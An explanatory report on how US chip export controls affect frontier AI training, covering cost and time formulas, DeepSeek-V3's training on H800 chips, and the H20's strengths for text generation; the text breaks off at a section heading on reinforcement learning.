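# How Compute Restrictions Slow Frontier AI Training: Cost, Cluster Size, Older Hardware and Fewer Experiments

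## What a training run needs and what the chip controls withhold

Compute restrictions are legal limits on who may buy or use the specialized chips that developers need to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most extensive are the US export controls on China, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in October 2022 and has revised several times since. These rules affect how many advanced chips a Chinese company can obtain, how fast those chips are and what they cost, but they don't forbid the company to train a model of a given size.

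The stated purpose of the chip controls is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which established the controls, cites weapons design, battlefield planning and surveillance as uses of advanced computing that the United States wants to hold back. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put more weight on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, explained the 2023 rule in detail but left open how much it would slow China's military use of large AI models.

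### Training one model on many chips

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text cut into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, the software measures the error (the loss), and a backward pass through the model calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Each such step covers a batch of perhaps several million tokens, and a full run repeats the step hundreds of thousands of times or more.

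Nearly all the work in a training run is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits. Analysts often convert other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds. The comparison depends on the number format, which is how many bits store each number. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit format (FP8) as in 16-bit format (FP16), but 8-bit arithmetic is less exact.

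A single chip would need centuries to complete a large training run, and it could not hold the model. In a common setup, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 1.6 trillion bytes during training, because the software stores corrections to the parameters, and running averages of those corrections, alongside the parameters. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory. Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. They give copies of the model to different groups of chips, and each group processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups combine their corrections so that all copies stay identical. Within a group, engineers place successive layers on different chips, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. They also split single layers across several chips, which then have to exchange data many times within every step.

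All this traffic runs over connections of very unequal speed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, feeds an H100 at about 3,350 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The next fastest links connect chips into a scale-up domain, a group that can work almost as one machine. In a standard H100 server, this domain has eight chips, each able to send the others 450 GB/s. Many servers are networked into a cluster to train one model, and a typical connection between servers carries about 50 GB/s per chip in each direction. Engineers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside the scale-up domain, but some traffic has to cross the slower network between servers in every step.

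A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work on the model, is commonly around 40 percent in large runs. Interruptions waste more time, and larger clusters have more parts that can fail. The chips work in lockstep, so one failed part can halt thousands of working chips until engineers restart the run from its last saved state, and the work since that save is lost.

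Cluster size also matters separately from the number of chips in a country. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It argued that the decisive factor is whether one Chinese lab can gather enough chips for itself, rather than the national total. It estimated that China could probably already match the largest American training runs of the time, at about 100,000 GPUs, but that pooling leftover and modified chips would stop working once a single run needed millions. On this view, a threefold national disadvantage might not hold back the best-supplied lab for some years, while smaller labs go short.

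### From model size to training time

Two formulas connect a model with the machines that train it. The compute follows from the size of the model and the amount of text:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the common approximation for training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 covers the forward pass (the prediction) and the backward pass (the correction). Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and in about twice as many operations in the backward pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, because the model uses a small part of its parameters for each piece of text. The rest fill memory but add little arithmetic.

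The time then depends on the cluster:

*training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization × share of time the cluster is running)*

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A lab with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, would average 3.6 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s at 40 percent utilization if the cluster ran 90 percent of the time. The run would take about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days, and use 9.3 million chip-hours. At a round price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $18.5 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

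| Change to the example | Training time | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 days | $18.5 million |
| Half as many chips | 77 days | $18.5 million |
| Chips one-third as fast, same hourly price | 116 days | $55.6 million |
| Utilization of 30 percent instead of 40 | 51 days | $24.7 million |
| Cluster running 75 percent of the time instead of 90 | 46 days | $22.2 million |
| $3 per chip-hour instead of $2 | 39 days | $27.8 million |

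Having fewer chips makes a training run take longer but no more expensive, at least when the lab rents by the hour. Higher chip prices only add to the bill. Slow chips, low utilization and frequent failures make the run both longer and more expensive. These factors multiply. The same model takes 370 days to train with half as many chips, each one-third as fast, at 30 percent utilization and running 75 percent of the time.

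A lab can try to make up for slower chips by using three in place of each fast one. This would restore the 39 days if utilization and uptime stayed the same, but both tend to drop because 30,000 chips have more results to combine and more parts to fail than 10,000. The lab then needs still more chips to make up the difference. The larger cluster usually draws more electricity as well, and a site with a fixed power supply may not have enough.

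### What the final run leaves for experiments

The formulas describe one run, but a lab needs compute for many. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, researchers test ideas on smaller models, compare data mixtures, generate synthetic text and train models that they never release. If a lab has a fixed stock of chips, using more of its compute for the final run leaves less for this other work.

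If the lab in the example keeps its 10,000 chips for a year, the 39-day run uses 11 percent of the year's compute and leaves 89 percent for everything else. With 2,500 chips and the same model, the final run would last 154 days and use 42 percent. Total compute would fall by a factor of four, but the compute left for experiments would fall by a factor of six. With 1,000 chips, the run would last longer than the year and leave nothing for experiments. The lab can protect its experiments only by training a smaller final model or by training final models less often.

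Published training costs usually leave out experiments. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model, or $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour. In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a US House committee, Allen (2025) pointed out that this figure covers only the last, successful pretraining run and omits the hundreds of experiments before it. A restricted lab can therefore report a cheap final run and still be short of compute. The shortage may also make later runs more expensive, since labs find cheaper training methods by experimenting.

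### The rules since October 2022

To compare chips across number formats, the Bureau multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. This score has been called total processing performance, or TPP, since 2023. An H100 scores about 15,800.

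- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security required a license for any chip that both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions. It would presume to deny most applications.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the test of link speed. From November 17, a data-center chip needed a license at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) reached 5.92. For a band of weaker chips, exporters to China had to notify the Bureau first.
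- April to July 2025: the government told Nvidia in April that the H20, a chip that passed the 2023 tests, needed a license after all. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses.
- December 2025: President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved customers in China. The formal rule, which the Federal Register (2026) printed on January 15, offers case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its US volume.
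- November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to rented chips. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to supply a data center in any country if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other listed countries. The threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is a combined TPP of 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s, on which the example run would take 17 months.

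In January 2025 the Bureau also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that had little practical effect. The Bureau never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Each of these tests affects a different term of the training-time formula. The 2022 limit on links would mainly have lowered utilization, since chips with slow links wait longer for one another. But a chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits, so a manufacturer could keep full arithmetic speed and reduce only the link speed. Nvidia did this with the H800, which Allen describes as a degraded H100 for the Chinese market, and sold it there legally until the 2023 rule. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

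The 2023 tests limit both a chip's peak speed and its performance density. The Bureau worried that buyers could combine many small chips, each below the speed limit, into a cluster as powerful as one made of restricted chips. The density limit makes that more expensive. CSET explains that density stands in for how advanced a chip is, because newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations into less area and usually train models at lower cost. To avoid the notification requirement, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 must have a density below 1.6, which means an area of more than 1,500 square millimeters. Today's machines can print a single piece of silicon of at most about 860 square millimeters in one exposure. A chip just under 2,400 needs only 750 square millimeters, so a designer who wants to sell freely in China must use a large, expensive piece of silicon that does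 about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 test measured memory speed, however, so the H20 could have very fast memory and still pass.

Renting chips remained legal for much longer than buying them. The 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips for their subsidiaries abroad, but CSET noted at the time that they could still rent the same chips from cloud providers, including American ones. For three years a lab without a legal way to own an H100 could train on one in another country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November 2026 rule aligns the protections on remote access with the controls on physical shipment.

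None of the rules in this list took away chips that Chinese companies already owned. CSET expected these companies to rely for a time on stockpiles and less advanced hardware, so a rule's effect should grow as competitors move to newer chips.

### Three meanings of "slow"

When people say that restrictions slow a lab, they may mean that it releases a comparable model later, that its model is weaker than a rival's on the same date, or that it pays more for the same model. Each claim rests on a different kind of evidence.

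A later release is the easiest effect to observe. Allen judged DeepSeek's models of January 2025 comparable to the best American models of summer 2024, a lag of about half a year. The lag also reflects other differences between the labs, such as money, staff and starting date, so it does not by itself measure the effect of chips. It can also understate that effect, because a lab that develops better methods under pressure may release on time but still later than it would have with the same methods and more chips, and nobody observes that earlier release.

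Research on scaling laws gives a rough estimate of how much weaker a model will be if a lab trains it by the same date with less compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.057 when the batch size stays fixed. At that rate, halving the compute raises the loss by about 4 percent, and cutting it to a tenth raises the loss by about 14 percent. To recover even the 4 percent through scale alone, a lab has to double its compute.

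Loss is an imperfect measure of usefulness. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar curve to success on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. It models the negative logarithm of the success rate as *E* + *C₀* ÷ *C*^α, where *C* is training compute, *E* is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and *C₀* and α are constants fitted to the benchmark. If the gains from a larger model and from more data have exponents β and γ, then α = βγ ÷ (β + γ) for a lab that divides its compute optimally between the two. For illustration, if β and γ are both 0.4, α is 0.2, and halving the compute raises *C₀* ÷ *C*^α, the part that more compute can reduce, by 15 percent. A restricted lab's model will score almost the same as its rival's where that part is already tiny, but the same shortage of compute produces a clear gap where it is still large,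 as one would expect on harder problems. Two models that tie on an old benchmark may therefore differ more on harder problems.

Higher cost is the hardest effect to see from outside, because a company that pays more can release the same model on the same day. In the example, chips one-third as fast raised the cost from $18.5 million to $55.6 million, and a lab that bought three times as many might lose little time. A large technology company could absorb the difference, but a start-up could not. This is close to CSIS's view that the controls are meant to raise the cost of entry until improvised clusters no longer suffice. A restricted lab also has some choice about which form the slowdown takes. With half the chips, it can train for twice as long, use half the compute or rent the missing half at the market price, so an on-time release is weak evidence that the restrictions had no effect on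 the lab.

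## DeepSeek-V3 and the H800: training with slower links between chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model trained on 2,048 H800s, which match the H100 in AI arithmetic but have slower links between chips. DeepSeek described the run in two unusually detailed papers, so outsiders can see fairly well how much the slower links hindered training and how much of the lost performance its engineers recovered.

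### What the chips send one another

Each way of splitting a training run puts a different load on the links.

When training is split by data, the chips must exchange a large volume of corrections in every step, but they can send much of it while the backward pass is still running.

Splitting a model by layers requires little communication between chips, but it leaves some of them idle. The chips holding the last layers wait for results from the earlier layers, and the chips holding the first layers later wait for the backward pass to return. Engineers call this idle time a bubble, and they shrink it by cutting each batch into smaller micro-batches that follow one another through the layers.

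When a layer is split across chips, each chip computes only a partial result, and the chips have to combine these results before the next calculation can begin. Engineers therefore normally split layers only across chips in the same server, where the links are fast.

A split by experts is possible only in a mixture-of-experts model. Many layers of such a model contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Because different chips hold different experts, every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the amount that one chip sends in each direction of this exchange as approximately

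*T* × *K* × *h* × (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*

where *T* is the number of tokens on the chip, *K* the number of experts per token, *h* the number of values that represent a token, and *N* the number of chips that share the experts. As *N* grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the volume levels off, but more of it has to cross the slow network between servers.

For V3, *K* is 8 and *h* is 7,168. DeepSeek sends each value out as one byte and returns it as two, for a total of about 172,000 bytes per token in each such layer. Sending all of it over a 50 GB/s network link would take 3.4 microseconds. The forward calculation for one token in one layer takes about 1.2 billion FLOP, or 3 microseconds at 400 trillion FLOP/s. A chip that calculated first and sent data afterwards would therefore do no arithmetic about half the time. DeepSeek similarly estimated a computation-to-communication ratio of roughly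 1:1.

### How the H800 differs from the H100

Nvidia had already slowed an older chip, the A100, for the Chinese market. According to Allen, it made the slower version, the A800, by blowing fuses on finished A100s, which reduced their link speed but not their processing power. US officials had assumed that a chip made to fit the rule would take years to develop. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reported that the A800 transferred data at 400 GB/s, down from the A100's 600 GB/s. The H800 followed in March 2023, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were among its first users, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

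An H100 can exchange data with the other chips in its server at 900 GB/s, counting both directions, and an H800 at 400 GB/s. That is 450 and 200 GB/s in each direction. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the second of DeepSeek's two papers, reports that the H800 reaches about 160 of those 200 GB/s in practice. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models.

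The links between DeepSeek's servers were as fast as those in a typical H100 cluster, at 50 GB/s per chip in each direction. Data moved four times as fast inside an H800 server as between servers, compared with nine times as fast for an H100 server. The H800's slower links inside the server most affected splitting individual layers across chips, which depends on those links. Splitting experts across many servers depends more on the links between servers, which were no slower.

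When the H800 came out, people in the industry expected a moderate slowdown. Naveen Rao, chief executive of the start-up MosaicML, estimated a slowdown of 10 to 30 percent, according to the Taipei Times (2023), and thought better algorithms could get around the limit for perhaps ten years. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, expected the gap between Chinese and American chips to grow quickly as training requirements rose.

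### The training run

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the chip-hours and calculates their cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
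| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These numbers are consistent with each other. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak. This simple formula leaves out the arithmetic in the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues measured 39 to 44 percent, depending on how they counted that arithmetic.

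DeepSeek thus reached normal utilization despite slow links. But it did most of its multiplication in 8-bit format, and utilization was only about 20 percent when measured against the chip's higher peak speed for 8-bit operations.

### How DeepSeek worked around the links

DeepSeek trained V3 without splitting within layers. It divided the model's layers into 16 stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Without the split within layers, each chip had to hold more, so the engineers saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, and by moving a running average of the parameters to the servers' ordinary memory.

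To hide the remaining traffic, DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which overlaps communication with calculation. It pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so that the data of one travel while the chip calculates for the other. It also feeds micro-batches into the layers from both ends, which shortens the bubble. With *P* stages, a standard schedule leaves each chip idle for

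(*P* − 1) × (*F* + *B*)

per step, where *F* and *B* are the times that one micro-batch needs for its forward and backward pass through a stage. DualPipe reduces this to

(*P* ÷ 2 − 1) × (*FB* + *B* − 3*W*)

where *FB* is the time for an overlapped pair and *W* is the part of the backward pass that calculates corrections to the parameters. With 16 stages, the first factor falls from 15 to 7. Zhao and colleagues still measured 2.06 seconds of bubble in a step of 19.93 seconds, so the chips stood idle for about a tenth of the time. DualPipe also needs two copies of the parameters in memory. The engineers had to build their own training software, and they adjusted by hand how much of each chip worked on communication.

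An H800 has 132 processor units, and DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of them, or 15 percent, to move data. These units passed tokens between the network and the links inside the server, added up results from different experts and converted number formats, while their circuits for matrix arithmetic sat unused. DeepSeek wrote special low-level instructions to keep this traffic from disturbing the other units, and in both papers it asked chip makers for a separate processor to take over this work.

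DeepSeek also changed the model to fit the network. V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers, 32 on each of eight servers, and each token goes to eight of them. Without a limit, those eight experts could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek's router picks at most four servers for each token, ranking them by the token's two best expert scores on each, and chooses experts only from those servers. Each token crosses the network once per server, and the faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. In the example above, this cuts the transfer time from 3.4 to 1.7 microseconds. It also limits the model's design, because a token can't be sent to its best expert if that expert is on a fifth server.

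Besides speeding up multiplication, FP8 took half the memory of 16-bit numbers and halved the data sent to the experts. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can make all the others that share its scale less accurate. DeepSeek therefore gave a separate scale to each group of 128 intermediate values and each block of 128 by 128 parameters.

When the H800 adds up 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products. The engineers had to move the totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products, which takes time. They also kept the router, the attention calculation and several other parts in higher precision, and sent the experts' results back in 16 bits. Before the main run, they trained two smaller models this way on about a trillion tokens each, and the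 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss in 16-bit training.

Nvidia's benchmarks of the same model on its own chips give some idea of how well this worked. The last column of the table estimates what training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take at each speed.

| System | Chips used | Tokens per second per chip | Chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 (DeepSeek) | 2,048 | 1,540 | 2.7 million |
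| H100 (Nvidia) | 1,024 | 1,412 | 2.9 million |
| GB200 (Nvidia) | 256 | 4,020 | 1.0 million |
| GB300 (Nvidia) | 256 | 4,730 | 0.9 million |

DeepSeek's H800s processed slightly more tokens per second than Nvidia's H100s, although Nvidia ran its test more than a year later. The comparison is not controlled, because Nvidia used a general-purpose library while DeepSeek tuned its software for one model on one cluster. A team that did the same with H100s might well go faster. This difference in software could hide Rao's 10 percent, but probably not a large handicap.

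The H100s did no better partly because they have the same bottleneck between servers. Nvidia found that with standard software, expert traffic would take nearly half of each step on an H100 cluster. The GB200 and GB300 systems connect up to 72 chips in one scale-up domain, which keeps all of V3's expert traffic on fast links. These chips also calculate faster and have more memory, and together the changes roughly triple the speed. DeepSeek's methods could make up for the H800's slow links, but they did not bring it up to the speed of the next generation.

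### What the $5.6 million includes

DeepSeek's figure is based on the rental price of the chips and excludes the experiments before the final run. Allen told Congress that it also left out post-training, but DeepSeek's breakdown includes $10,000 for that stage. The breakdown does not, however, include the cost of training the R1-series reasoning model whose answers DeepSeek used in post-training.

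DeepSeek's chip-hour count is credible. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gets the same total for pretraining by multiplying DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens by the 14.8 trillion training tokens, but this only shows that the published numbers are consistent. Nvidia's H100 result is better evidence because it comes from a different team and implies a total within 10 percent of DeepSeek's. Outsiders can count V3's parameters but have to trust DeepSeek on the number of tokens.

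A company spends more than the cost of a single training run. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shares these chips with its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, and also uses them for research and for serving customers. The estimate is far less certain than the chip-hours of the V3 run. But even if it is several times too high, a competitor with $5.6 million could not have repeated what DeepSeek did.

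The figure is useful for comparison with the final run of a similar model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, head of the American lab Anthropic, wrote that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold per year, and he put V3 about a factor of two behind the American models on the same scale. He concluded that it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as those models. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost a little less than a fifth as much.

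Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favors stricter controls, and his factor of two is a rough judgment, but his annual rate has some independent support. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cites a long-run trend in which better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, while hardware doubles its performance per dollar every two years. Together these also cut the cost of a given result about fourfold per year. So V3 was cheap, but probably not much cheaper than the trend would predict.

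### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Some analysts concluded that the controls had backfired, because a shortage of good chips had forced Chinese labs to become efficient enough not to need them. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) had made a similar argument in *Whack-a-Chip* a month before V3 appeared. Drawing mainly on a model that the Chinese company Tencent had trained on the weaker but still legal H20, they concluded that better software can overcome limits on hardware. A commentary from the think tank Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), describes Chinese labs as working around their constraints and gives DeepSeek as its example, though it accepts that the controls limit Chinese compute.

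There is good evidence that the H800's slower links shaped some of DeepSeek-V3's design. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided splitting layers across chips because of those links, and designed the four-server rule around the speeds of the H800's two kinds of link. But most of the other methods would have helped even without export controls. H100 clusters have the same slow network between servers, and all chips of that generation add up 8-bit products with the same limited precision.

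Slow links are a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's choice of a mixture-of-experts model. By DeepSeek's count, V3 needs 250 billion FLOP per token in training, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The design saves arithmetic, which the H800 did at full speed, but adds traffic between chips, which the H800 handled badly. It makes more sense for a lab with too few chips. DeepSeek had a network with room for 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints." With eight times as many chips at the same efficiency, pretraining would have taken one week instead of eight. But a shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation, since well-supplied Western companies also build mixture-of-experts models.

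DeepSeek had other reasons to be good at this work. High-Flyer trades by algorithm, and Allen notes that such firms have long worked to make their own data centers run faster and more cheaply. Nvidia's technical support also helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, according to company records that John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, cited in a January 2026 letter (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026). Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, based partly on unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s.

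RAND objects that if scarcity produced better innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. This is a good argument that compute matters, but a lab can get more out of each chip than its rivals and still be behind them. RAND's stronger point, which Amodei also makes, is that labs with more chips can use the same methods. For example, DeepSeek published DeepEP, its software for expert traffic, and Nvidia used it to reach the H100 speed in the table above. If both labs use a method that doubles what each chip achieves, the lab with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute.

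Whether efficiency defeats the controls therefore depends on their aim. A restricted lab that needs half as much compute for a given model will get that model sooner, even if its rivals have better models by then. As training takes less compute, the controls become less effective at keeping a particular military use out of reach. Their ability to preserve a lead is less affected, as long as the lab's rivals can use the efficient methods too.

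The H800 was also a legal product. Allen reports that officials understood by December 2022 that such chips undermined the policy, but the government did not act until October 2023. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) described that action as closing a loophole. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over the preceding year, though not all of this was for H800s. DeepSeek has not published when it bought its H800s, but Amodei thinks they probably shipped before the ban. An Nvidia spokesman said that DeepSeek had "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," according to Profit's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*.

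NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reported a senior US official's claim that DeepSeek also obtained H100s after the United States had banned their sale to China. Reuters could not verify how many it had. V3's design supports DeepSeek's account that it trained the model on H800s. Nvidia's best configuration for the same model on H100s splits the attention layers across pairs of chips, the kind of split that DeepSeek gave up because of the H800's slow links. The design is weaker evidence about which chips DeepSeek used for its experiments.

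V3 is thus strong evidence that the 2022 limit on link speed did little to slow a capable lab. It is much weaker evidence that the later rules did little, because DeepSeek's chips had the full arithmetic speed of an H100, and software can't raise a chip's maximum arithmetic speed. DeepSeek also still seems to want faster hardware. In February 2026 a senior US official said that the company had trained its next model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, the generation of the GB200 and GB300, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

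## The H20: a chip strong in memory and weak in arithmetic

The H800 had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. The October 2023 rule limited arithmetic instead of links, so Nvidia replaced the H800 with the H20, which has fast links but slow arithmetic. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. At that score, the H100's 814-square-millimeter silicon is large enough to avoid the notification requirement, so Nvidia could reuse it and limit its arithmetic. Nvidia also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100 has.

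| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 296 | 1,979 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 148 | 990 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Links inside the server, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Approximate price | $11,500 | $33,000 |

The prices are rough. The H20 price comes from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by IFP, a Washington think tank that opposes large chip sales to China. The H100 price is an estimate that assumes an H100 costs 2.85 times as much as an H20, which is the ratio between H800 and H20 rents. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses rents of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20.

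### DeepSeek-V3's training run on H20s

At equal utilization, 6.7 H20s do the arithmetic of one H100 or H800. With 2,048 H20s, DeepSeek would have needed a little over a year for the V3 run instead of just under two months. To finish in the same time, it would have needed about 13,700 H20s.

| | 2,048 H100s | 13,700 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips | $67 million | $158 million |
| Servers with eight chips each | 256 | about 1,710 |
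| Network switches | 96 | about 640 |
| Maximum power of the servers | 2.6 megawatts | 13 megawatts |

The switch count assumes two layers of switches with 64 ports each. A switch in the lower layer connects 32 chips and uses its other 32 ports to reach the upper layer, so 64 chips need three switches. This network can connect at most 2,048 chips. A larger cluster needs a third layer or several parallel networks, such as DeepSeek's eight, which together can connect up to 16,384 chips.

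IFP lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H200s, which draw as much power as H100s. The chips account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, and the rest of the server, including its processors, fans and network cards, accounts for the other 4.6. An H20 draws at most 400 watts instead of 700. If the rest of the server still takes 4.6 kilowatts, a server with eight H20s would draw up to 7.8 kilowatts, and the cluster would draw about five times as much as the original.

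The H20's lower price partly offsets this. If an H800 rents for $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed, an H20 would rent for about 70 cents, and the $5.6 million run would cost $13 million on H20s. The extra expense would be unwelcome to a large company but wouldn't prevent the run.

Equal utilization is a simplification. The H20's links are fast relative to its arithmetic speed, so it spends less time waiting for data from other chips, and most of DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800 would be unnecessary. But an H20 cluster would have many more chips to coordinate. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the costs per token imply that one H800 did the training work of about nine H20s, not 6.7. The tests used small models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the ratio may be different for a model like V3, but the result suggests that the estimate of 13,700 H20s is more likely too low than too high.

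### Why the same chip is good at generating text

For text generation, the H20 is about as good as the H100 and sometimes better. This depends on how often a chip can use each parameter after fetching it from memory.

In training, the whole text is known in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. It fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Training is therefore arithmetic-limited, meaning that arithmetic takes up most of the time and faster memory would help little.

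When a model generates text, each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory again for every token. Generating several texts at once lets them share each read, but with only a few texts the chip still spends most of its time fetching parameters, which makes the work memory-limited.

Take a model with 30 billion parameters, all active, stored in one byte each. Fetching them takes 9.0 milliseconds on an H100 and 7.5 on an H20. The arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds per token on an H100 and 0.20 on an H20. If a chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

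| Tokens processed together | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (generating 16 texts) | 9.0 ms | 7.5 ms |
| 128 (generating 128 texts) | 9.0 ms | 26 ms |
| 4,096 (a forward pass in training) | 124 ms | 830 ms |

The H20 is faster than the H100 with 16 texts at once but almost three times slower with 128. Long texts improve the H20's relative performance. To avoid repeating work, the chip keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a cache, and it must reread each text's cache for every new token. If each cache takes up half a gigabyte, the H100 has room for 100 texts beside the model and produces about 4,200 tokens per second, while the H20 has room for 132 and produces about 4,900.

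Measured results are similar. In *Ban the H20*, Somala puts the H20's peak output at 20 percent above the H100's. He gives typical utilization as about 10 percent in generation and 30 to 50 percent in training. Because generation leaves about 90 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, a manufacturer can remove most of that idle capacity with little effect on generation.

But this advantage depends on the model. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that shrinks the cache by more than 90 percent. With the smaller cache, the H100 in the example could work on far more texts at once, while the H20 has already reached the limit of its arithmetic. Somala accepts that such methods widen the lead of faster chips on short and medium texts, but he expects very long texts to remain limited by memory.

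IFP estimated that customers would have installed about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. Together, these chips equal about 220,000 H100s in arithmetic and 1.7 million in memory bandwidth.

### Reinforcement learning moves training toward generation

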